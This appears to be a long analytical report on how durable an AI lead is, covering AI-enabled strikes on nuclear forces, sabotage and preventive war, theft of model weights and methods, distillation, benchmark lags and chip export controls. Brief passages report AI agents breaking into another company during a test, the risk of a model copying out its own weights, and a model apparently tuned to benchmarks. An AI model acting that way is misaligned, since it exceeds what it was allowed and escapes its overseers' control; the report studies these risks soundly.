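Winter-Levy considers submarines the hardest target. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and it gets distorted and is harder to pick out as noise from ships grows. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the strike.

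AI might help find a rival's submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, directing underwater drones, or hacking the systems the rival's navy uses to communicate with them. Winter-Levy expects the rival to respond by jamming sensors and using decoys, which can be as simple as an underwater loudspeaker that plays recordings of a submarine.

Road-mobile launchers are more exposed. China displays many of its launchers at parades in Beijing, and anyone can use the images to train a system to recognise launchers in satellite pictures. Winter-Levy thinks AI could reduce an attacker's search area by orders of magnitude.

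The rival can respond cheaply here too, by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. A launcher that moves at 20 km/h for half an hour after the last sighting could be anywhere within an area of about 310 square kilometres. At 40 km/h, the area is four times as large, about 1,260 square kilometres. The real areas would be smaller because launchers can't drive everywhere, but the rival can enlarge them without matching the leader's AI.

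Launch networks may be the rival's weakest point. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, leaders in bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-targeted strikes, but the digital links between them and their weapons are not. Second-best AI also protects a rival less against cyberattack than against other kinds of attack. However, the attacker can't safely rehearse on the real network, and the rival can rely on it less by giving crews orders in advance.

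These arguments make a strong case that AI like today's, applied to today's sensors, would not give any state a reliable disarming strike. They apply less to AI far better than any human scientist. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods that are very hard to anticipate. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century's worth of progress, and the newest American missile submarines would face technology that would otherwise have arrived decades after their planned retirement. For example, superconductors that work at higher temperatures could make it more practical to detect the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull. AI shows promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues note that there was no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

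Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster than the state can adapt, there may be a "window of vulnerability" in which its weapons are exposed. He adds that even if AI changed fast, the laws of physics would still apply, and militaries would still need to test systems and rewrite plans.

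The danger to a rival depends on the type of breakthrough as well as its speed. A leader that fills the ocean with sensors or builds thousands of interceptors gives its rival months or years of warning. But the rival may not notice if the leader's AI gets much better at interpreting the satellite images and intercepted signals the leader already collects. This improvement would threaten mobile launchers much more than submarines, so a short AI lead would be more dangerous to a state that depends mainly on launchers than to one with quiet submarines at sea.

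### What the rival can do while the lead is opening

A rival could act before the leader finishes building its AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals will sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat would deter any state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

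Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised this proposal in a RAND publication, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because intelligence is unreliable and no obvious threshold separates acceptable progress from dangerous progress. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it. Worst of all, both sides would be ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

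These are good reasons to doubt that sabotage could permanently stop a rival's AI programme, but a follower that is a few months behind may only need to cause a delay. If it secretly corrupts a training run that takes two months to repeat, the leader loses two months of its lead. This would not require destroying hundreds of targets, but the follower would have to get into a well-guarded project and risk retaliation.

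A preventive war would be a far more drastic response. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state might accept the risk of nuclear war if it expected the United States to use advanced AI to destroy it as an independent country. But this fear depends on three beliefs, all of which a rival may well doubt: that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten other states' survival.

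A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Let *D* be the harm that the follower would suffer if the leader gained and used a decisive advantage, and *q* the probability that this will happen if the follower does nothing. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *A* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is then better than waiting only if

*s* × *q* × *D* > *A*.

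Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working. If the follower is certain of all three beliefs, it attacks when *D* is more than twice *A*. If it gives each belief a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, *q* is 12.5%, and *D* has to be more than 16 times *A*. A nuclear war could be about as bad for the follower as domination by the leader, so a full-scale attack meets neither threshold. A covert operation would do the follower far less harm and could be worthwhile even if it thinks the danger is small. Sabotage is therefore much more likely than war, although a limited strike that carries only some risk of nuclear escalation lies between them.

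Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if they arrive abruptly, it has a stronger incentive to strike early. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree widely about the likelihood of preventive conflict, which Hendrycks and colleagues rate as very likely and Burdette and colleagues as unlikely. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what creates pressure for such an attack. The newsletter Import AI sees a dilemma in their work, because leaders who believe that AI will be extremely powerful are better prepared for it but may also be more willing to attack.

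RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which China was ahead and American participants had to decide how to respond. How seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China depended on how valuable they thought a first-mover advantage in AGI would be. They also wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether that advantage would last. Because the participants were Americans in a game, their choices are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

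The leader could promise not to use its advantage, but Patell and Guest explain why a rival might not believe this. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had overwhelming power. Even an honest government might be replaced, or might want more once it had the power. A temporary lead makes the promise easier to believe, because the leader has to keep it only until the rival catches up. A leader that boasts that its advantage will be permanent gives its rival a reason to act early.

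The rival might attack before it catches up in AI, so the time the leader has to prepare depends little on how long its AI lead lasts. If the leader needs 24 months to build missile defences and the rival would attack after 12, a longer lead doesn't help unless it also speeds up construction. A longer lead may even frighten the rival into attacking sooner.

The follower can also protect itself without attacking anyone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it is explicitly not a plan to win the AI race. Mazarr's similar proposal includes hiding, dispersing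 and defending AI facilities and building spares. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

Mazarr's proposal relies partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, giving each side time to respond. A rapid software intelligence explosion would leave less time, so the follower would be safer if it prepared before the leader pulled ahead. With the technology it already has, it could build decoys, add launchers and keep more submarines at sea. It could also put its missiles on alert to launch at the first sign of attack, but this would leave its leaders little time to recognise a false alarm.

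Such preparations lengthen the leader's task because a strike that would have worked against the old force may no longer be enough. In the first section's illustration, automated research had to add at least 23 months to a seven-month lead. If sabotage sets the leader back two more months and the rival's preparations add six months to the building time, automated research has to add at least 31 months.

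## How theft of models and research secrets shrinks a lead

Like sabotage, theft counts towards E, the erosion of the lead in the first section's inequality, but it moves the follower forward instead of slowing the leader down. How much of the lead a theft removes depends on what the thief takes. A copy of the leader's best model makes the follower's AI as good as the leader's at once, but the benefit fades. Stolen research methods are no use until the follower trains a new model, but they can help with every model it trains from then on.

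### What a thief gains

Model weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal because the thief avoids the cost of training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND (2024) estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

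A thief learns much less from weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they reveal the architecture but few other research insights. He adds that a state short of chips could not profit from selling access, because the original developer could run the model more cheaply. Being unable to sell access matters less to a government that wants the model for its own hackers or weapons designers.

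Stolen research methods are more valuable than stolen models in the long run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would not have had a model to use, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. A thief also needs enough chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method. Some methods keep their value for only a few weeks, because rivals discover them independently or better methods replace them, while others could stay valuable for years.

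Raw training data is probably less useful to a thief, since developers take much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Knowing how the leader cleans and selects its data is more useful, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify that knowledge as a method.

Stolen chip and data-centre designs take the longest to help a follower, because it must first manufacture the chips or build the data centre, and it may lack the factories to do so. But unlike stolen weights and training methods, these designs could reduce the follower's shortage of computing power.

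### One theft from a nine-month lead

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and the follower steals from it once. Assume also that a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods have roughly tripled effective compute each year, and that the computing power used for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these increase effective compute about 15-fold a year, so before the theft the leader has about 7.6 times (15^0.75) as much effective compute as the follower.

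Assume also that both sides keep progressing at this rate, that the follower steals all of the leader's methods if it steals any, and that it needs six months to train a model with them. The table shows the effective compute used to train the leader's best model as a multiple of that used to train the best model the follower has.

| What the follower steals | On the day | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
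|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Weights | 1 (no gap) | 2 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Methods, with equal computing power | 7.6 | 7.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Methods, with a fifth of the leader's computing power | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Both, with equal computing power | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, with a fifth of the leader's computing power | 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 5 |

If the follower steals only the weights, the gap closes at once but is back to its old size after nine months, when the follower's own research produces a model as good as the stolen one. The lead returns even sooner if it is measured as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. As soon as the leader improves its model, the follower is again nine months from matching it, because the theft did not advance the follower's own research. Having less computing power does not change the figures in this row, but a follower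 with a fifth of the leader's chips can run only a fifth as many copies of the stolen model as the leader can.

How much of the lead a follower removes by stealing the leader's methods depends on why it was behind. If the two have equal computing power, the whole 7.6-fold gap comes from the leader's better methods, so stealing them removes it. If the follower has a fifth of the leader's computing power, chips account for a factor of five and methods for only about 1.5, so the theft cuts the lead from nine months to about seven. Stolen hardware designs that made the follower's computing power 25% more effective would cut the lead by about one more month, once the follower had built the hardware.

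The example may overstate the importance of chips, since xAI used much more training compute than Moonshot but had no visible lead over it. If so, methods explain more of the lead, and stealing them would save the follower more time. But a thief is unlikely to get every method, and the follower keeps its gain only if it then invents new methods as fast as the leader. If it had been nine months behind because it waited for the leader's methods to become public, it would fall nine months behind again as the stolen methods went out of date.

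A single project in the follower country could have as much computing power as a company in the leading country, even if the follower has much less overall. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of computing capacity at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and China as a whole 15%. A Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of the country's chips would therefore have at least as much as OpenAI.

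Stealing a model's weights would help a follower much more once AI can do most AI research, because the follower would gain a research staff as well as a product. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it could run as many AI researchers, and the gap might not reopen. If it had a fifth of the leader's chips, it would start from the same level but fall behind again, since the leader could run five times as many AI researchers and would have more computing power for experiments.

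### How well companies protect their models

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND defined five levels of security according to the attackers that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Outsiders using common attacks, but not insiders |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
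| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A follower trying to close a military gap would probably make theft a top priority, so a leader would need level 5 security to be reasonably safe. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The 32 experts it interviewed disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Work on level 5 is still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision of its requirements, and an IFP essay that some of the RAND researchers contributed to calls for a national effort to reach it.

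Companies do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that the leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, perhaps with some level 4 measures in place. She stressed that this was her own estimate. If she is right, these laboratories could not reliably stop a determined state.

Methods are harder to protect than weights. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and a company can keep all the copies on a few guarded systems. Methods are spread across code, documents and the memories of the staff, and some of the most important ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined a separate set of five levels for methods, as Dean (2025) had already done in *Security Forecast* for a scenario of AI development. They note that a company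 might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its methods.

The upper levels would also slow the leader's own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and on which colleagues can discuss what. If security slowed research by 10%, the leader would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. In the example above, that loss is worth accepting to prevent a follower with equal computing power from stealing all the leader's methods, which would shorten the lead by nine months. The two losses are closer if the follower has a fifth of the leader's computing power, because the theft would then shorten the lead by about two months.

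Commercial pressure works against tighter security. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of staff complaints about weak security, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Staff could see technical details of many projects they did not work on. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, now reviews its internal tools regularly, and keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work separate from its main codebase. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security.

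### What people have stolen so far

The best-documented case involves designs for AI computing systems. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He also founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, which told potential backers it would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports.

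In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge let the trade-secret convictions stand and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

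The case is little evidence of how much theft shrinks a lead, because it established that Ding took the designs but not that anyone built a working system from them. But Ding began copying files in May 2022, and the authorities didn't arrest him until March 2024, 22 months later. A thief who took training methods for that long could pass on 22 months of research, more than twice a nine-month lead, before anyone stopped him.

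OpenAI has had at least one confirmed theft of information, in 2023, when an outsider broke into its systems and took details about GPT-4. The company says the intruder reached only message channels open to all its staff. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express, he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. A court has not yet decided the case.

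Model weights have also leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time became permanently public. The models were Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. A public leak helps every follower, but neither case was a state stealing a rival's best closed model. No such theft has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful spy would try to hide it. The US government has also accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which the next section covers.

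### Whether secrecy will get easier

Daniel Kokotajlo expects theft to matter less as AI takes over research. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he argues that spies did well during the Industrial Revolution because they had decades to work and an entire economy to steal from, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas in one place during a boom of only a few years or months. He has since added that once AI systems did the research, hardly anyone would know the important secrets, so few people could be recruited as spies. He also expects the leader's better AI to make its computers harder to break into.

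His other argument, mentioned earlier, is that spying won't speed up as much as research will. A method that takes six months to steal and put to use could therefore be obsolete by the time the follower has it working.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of a software intelligence explosion, agrees that spying and hacking would decline once AI replaced human researchers. But he thinks they account for only a small share of the technology that spreads between countries. Companies also publish results and sell products, and rivals learn from both. His example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list reasoning models as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reproduce. Davidson sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor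 had.

Kokotajlo replies that this assumes both sides have similar AI. During a fast intelligence explosion, AI that was six months behind might take so long to copy a product that the copy would be out of date by the time it was finished. Davidson agrees that this is plausible but points out that the follower would get nearly equal AI once the explosion faded, and would have time to catch up if the leader still needed years to build up its industry. Their disagreement therefore depends less on spying than on how long the explosion lasts and how quickly the leader can build factories.

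The record so far supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. The Ding case depended on an employee, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even low-skilled attackers could exploit people, so having fewer people who know the secrets should help. The record gives less support to his belief that it would be easy to keep AI workers from leaking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could try to copy its own weights out. Better AI also does not reliably favour the defender yet. In July 2026, outside researchers used an Anthropic model to help them get into some of OpenAI's internal systems, then told the company.

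Even if Kokotajlo is right about a company run by AI, many employees of today's companies know their methods, and staff will probably keep that knowledge until AI can do nearly all the research. A follower therefore has its best chance to steal before the leader's research speeds up. If it stole the first model that can automate AI research, it could begin its own intelligence explosion at about the same time as the leader, and the leader's remaining advantage would be its chips.

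## How fast followers catch up by copying, open models and their own research

A follower can catch up without stealing anything by reading the leader's publications, studying the products the leader sells, training models on those products' answers and doing its own research. By most measurements in 2026, the best Chinese and open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best American models. The United States tries to lengthen that lead mainly by limiting China's supply of advanced chips.

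### Why following costs less than leading

The leader has to find out whether an approach works, and it pays for the attempts that fail. Once it succeeds, the follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often tell roughly how to get there from papers or the product itself. An Epoch AI analysis, collected on its page *Open-weight models*, concluded that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rivalled OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, at a thirtieth of the cost.

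Finding an unknown security flaw may take a stronger AI model than exploiting one whose repair has been published, because the repair shows where the flaw is. Firefox's programmers publish security repairs before every user has received them. In an October 2026 study, Epoch AI gave such repairs to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

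Matching an old model also takes less computing power every year. The last section used the usual estimate, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold a year. In 2025 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, put the yearly fall at 16- to 60-fold. The estimates probably differ mostly because they cover different sources of progress. The lower ones measure progress in training algorithms, while an estimate for the whole development process, mentioned earlier, was tenfold. A follower that only has to match an old model's test scores can also use better data, distillation and tuning aimed at the tests.

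How long a lead lasts depends heavily on how fast the computing power needed to match a given model falls. Suppose a follower can use only a tenth of the computing power that the leader used on a model. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the follower has to wait about 25 months to match that model. If it falls 16-fold a year, the wait is ten months, and at 60-fold it is about seven. The measured lags fit the higher estimates better, although a follower can also shorten its wait by using more computing power.

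Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

Followers also improve their own methods. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train the May 2025 version of R1, which scored 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. At its recent pace, the frontier takes almost half a year to gain six points, and 45% more computing power explains only part of Kimi's gain over R1. The rest came from better methods, but the scores don't show whether Chinese researchers invented them, read about them or copied them.

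### Learning from the leader's answers

In distillation, a follower sends the stronger model many questions, for example about debugging code, and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. For the price of ordinary access, the follower gets good examples that the leader had to collect or find by trial and error. A published paper usually doesn't provide such examples of the skill itself.

Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models on a large scale. It cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who said that distillation lets laboratories avoid investing in their own data pipelines. It adds that the laboratories use American models as research tools. The US government has made similar accusations, but several leading Chinese laboratories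 deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic's account is not neutral, because it sells the models in question and wants Congress to act. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves.

The leader can make distillation harder by hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the follower sees only the final answer. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026 and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. The leader can also restrict who uses the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A follower without access has no outputs to copy. But restricting access reduces the income the company needs to pay for its next model.

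### Measuring how far behind the followers are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, treats AI models like students taking an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then fits trend lines to the best American and Chinese models and measures the delay between them. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, using nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored 800 points, about the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, released the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. A 400-point advantage on this scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about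 93% of the time.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that are not public. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

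*How far behind are open models*, by the researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark, reports a similar pattern across more models, with the gap between open and closed models almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, however, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the developer's own.

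In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, where a model has to find its own way from one computer to the next. In these attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

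The table gives these measurements and others by the same organisations.

| Source and date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | 6 months |
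| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The rows don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, but Epoch AI's figure for October is at the top of the later range. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose from three months to four. The organisations use different tests, and not all open models are Chinese, since some American companies publish weights too. For Chinese models alone, Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, as the first section explained.

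A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older, with both scoring 51 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. But the best closed model available by then scored 60.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one ranking of web programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's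 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

A week after the release, the British and American testing bodies published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did better than any earlier open model they had tested, but much worse than the leading American ones:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
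|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Browser flaws (of 41) that the model could use to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |

The evaluators called their results preliminary, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single test. They also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the American models from helping with attacks. Customers don't get these unrestricted versions, so a follower can't easily collect examples of advanced hacking from them, which may be one reason K3 was weaker at hacking than at web programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation.

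Others suspected that K3 was better at tests than at real work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found it brittle in ways that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks, though his company, Anthropic, competes with Moonshot. The blogger Zvi, who had no such conflict of interest, also thought in *On Kimi K3* that K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. He estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six.

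Later rankings disagreed just as widely. In October, Robert Lea of the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. He used a single test, on which the two models scored 81.1 and 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a much larger gap on the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Part of that gap arose because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. But when two models get most of the answers right, as on Lea's test, their scores can't differ by much even if one model is far more capable.

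### What test scores leave out

A model that can do something once may not do it reliably. In the simulated attack, K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten and the best American model in seven out of ten. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, K3 would complete each step about 93% of the time and the American model about 99%, so a test of single steps would show a gap of only about six points.

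An attacker can partly make up for unreliability by trying again. With a 10% chance of success each time, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance that at least one works. But the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real network the first few failures might alert the people defending it. Reliability therefore matters most in an operation that must succeed the first time, such as an attack on a rival's nuclear launch network.

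If the leader holds back a model for three months before releasing it, outsiders will underestimate its lead by up to three months. The follower may hold models back too. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models private, so a lag calculated from open models could overstate how far behind China is.

Test scores also leave out how many copies of a model each side has the chips to run, which matters when the work is searching millions of lines of code or analysing satellite images. Chinese developers partly offset their shortage of chips with cheaper models. AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If prices reflected only computing power, DeepSeek could do about 45 times as much of this work with the same chips. But prices also reflect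 profit margins, and DeepSeek's may be squeezed by what Lea describes as a brutal price war among Chinese AI companies.

### How much chips can lengthen a lead

Computing power is the hardest part of the lead for followers to copy. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Part of the gap is that Huawei's chips are less powerful. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. It also has twice the memory and moves data to and from it about five times as fast.

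China also lacks some of the equipment for making better chips. Export controls keep it from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It can't yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips.

Anthropic thinks that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped distillation. It cites a study that found stronger controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The last section's assumptions allow a rough estimate of the lead this would give. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year and both sides use the same methods, an 11-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 10 to 11 months. If the follower's methods were also a year out of date, which would divide its effective compute by three, the lead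 would be 15 to 16 months. A 24-month lead would require about 225 times as much effective compute as the follower has.

By this calculation, the lower half of Anthropic's range looks possible, but only if the leader protects its methods as well as its chips. As in the last section, the calculation may overstate the value of chips. But Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods, which would make chips more valuable.

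A 12-month lead would be long enough to convert and use new software, for which an earlier section allowed ten months. Even a 24-month lead would be too short to build and use a weapon, which takes 27 months in the first section's illustration. Anthropic is more optimistic and writes that a government can field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years", which is much faster than the Pentagon managed with ChatGPT.

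### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have got round US export controls partly through smuggling. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies may not sell to China.

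The other way is to rent chips abroad. In 2023 the United States banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But the rule did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that bought the chips itself and sold computing time on them to a Chinese customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Imports of AI chips to Southeast Asia then rose sharply. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models there.

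In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, moved to close this route by announcing a rule that extends the controls to remote access (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or a linked group. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

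The limit is low enough to obstruct training a frontier model. At 16-bit precision, a common format for AI training, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about 90 days at full speed to do the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5, and real training runs are slower. It would need more than 20 years to do the estimated 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. But a Chinese company might still rent clusters just below the limit in several unconnected data centres and use them to run models and do small experiments.

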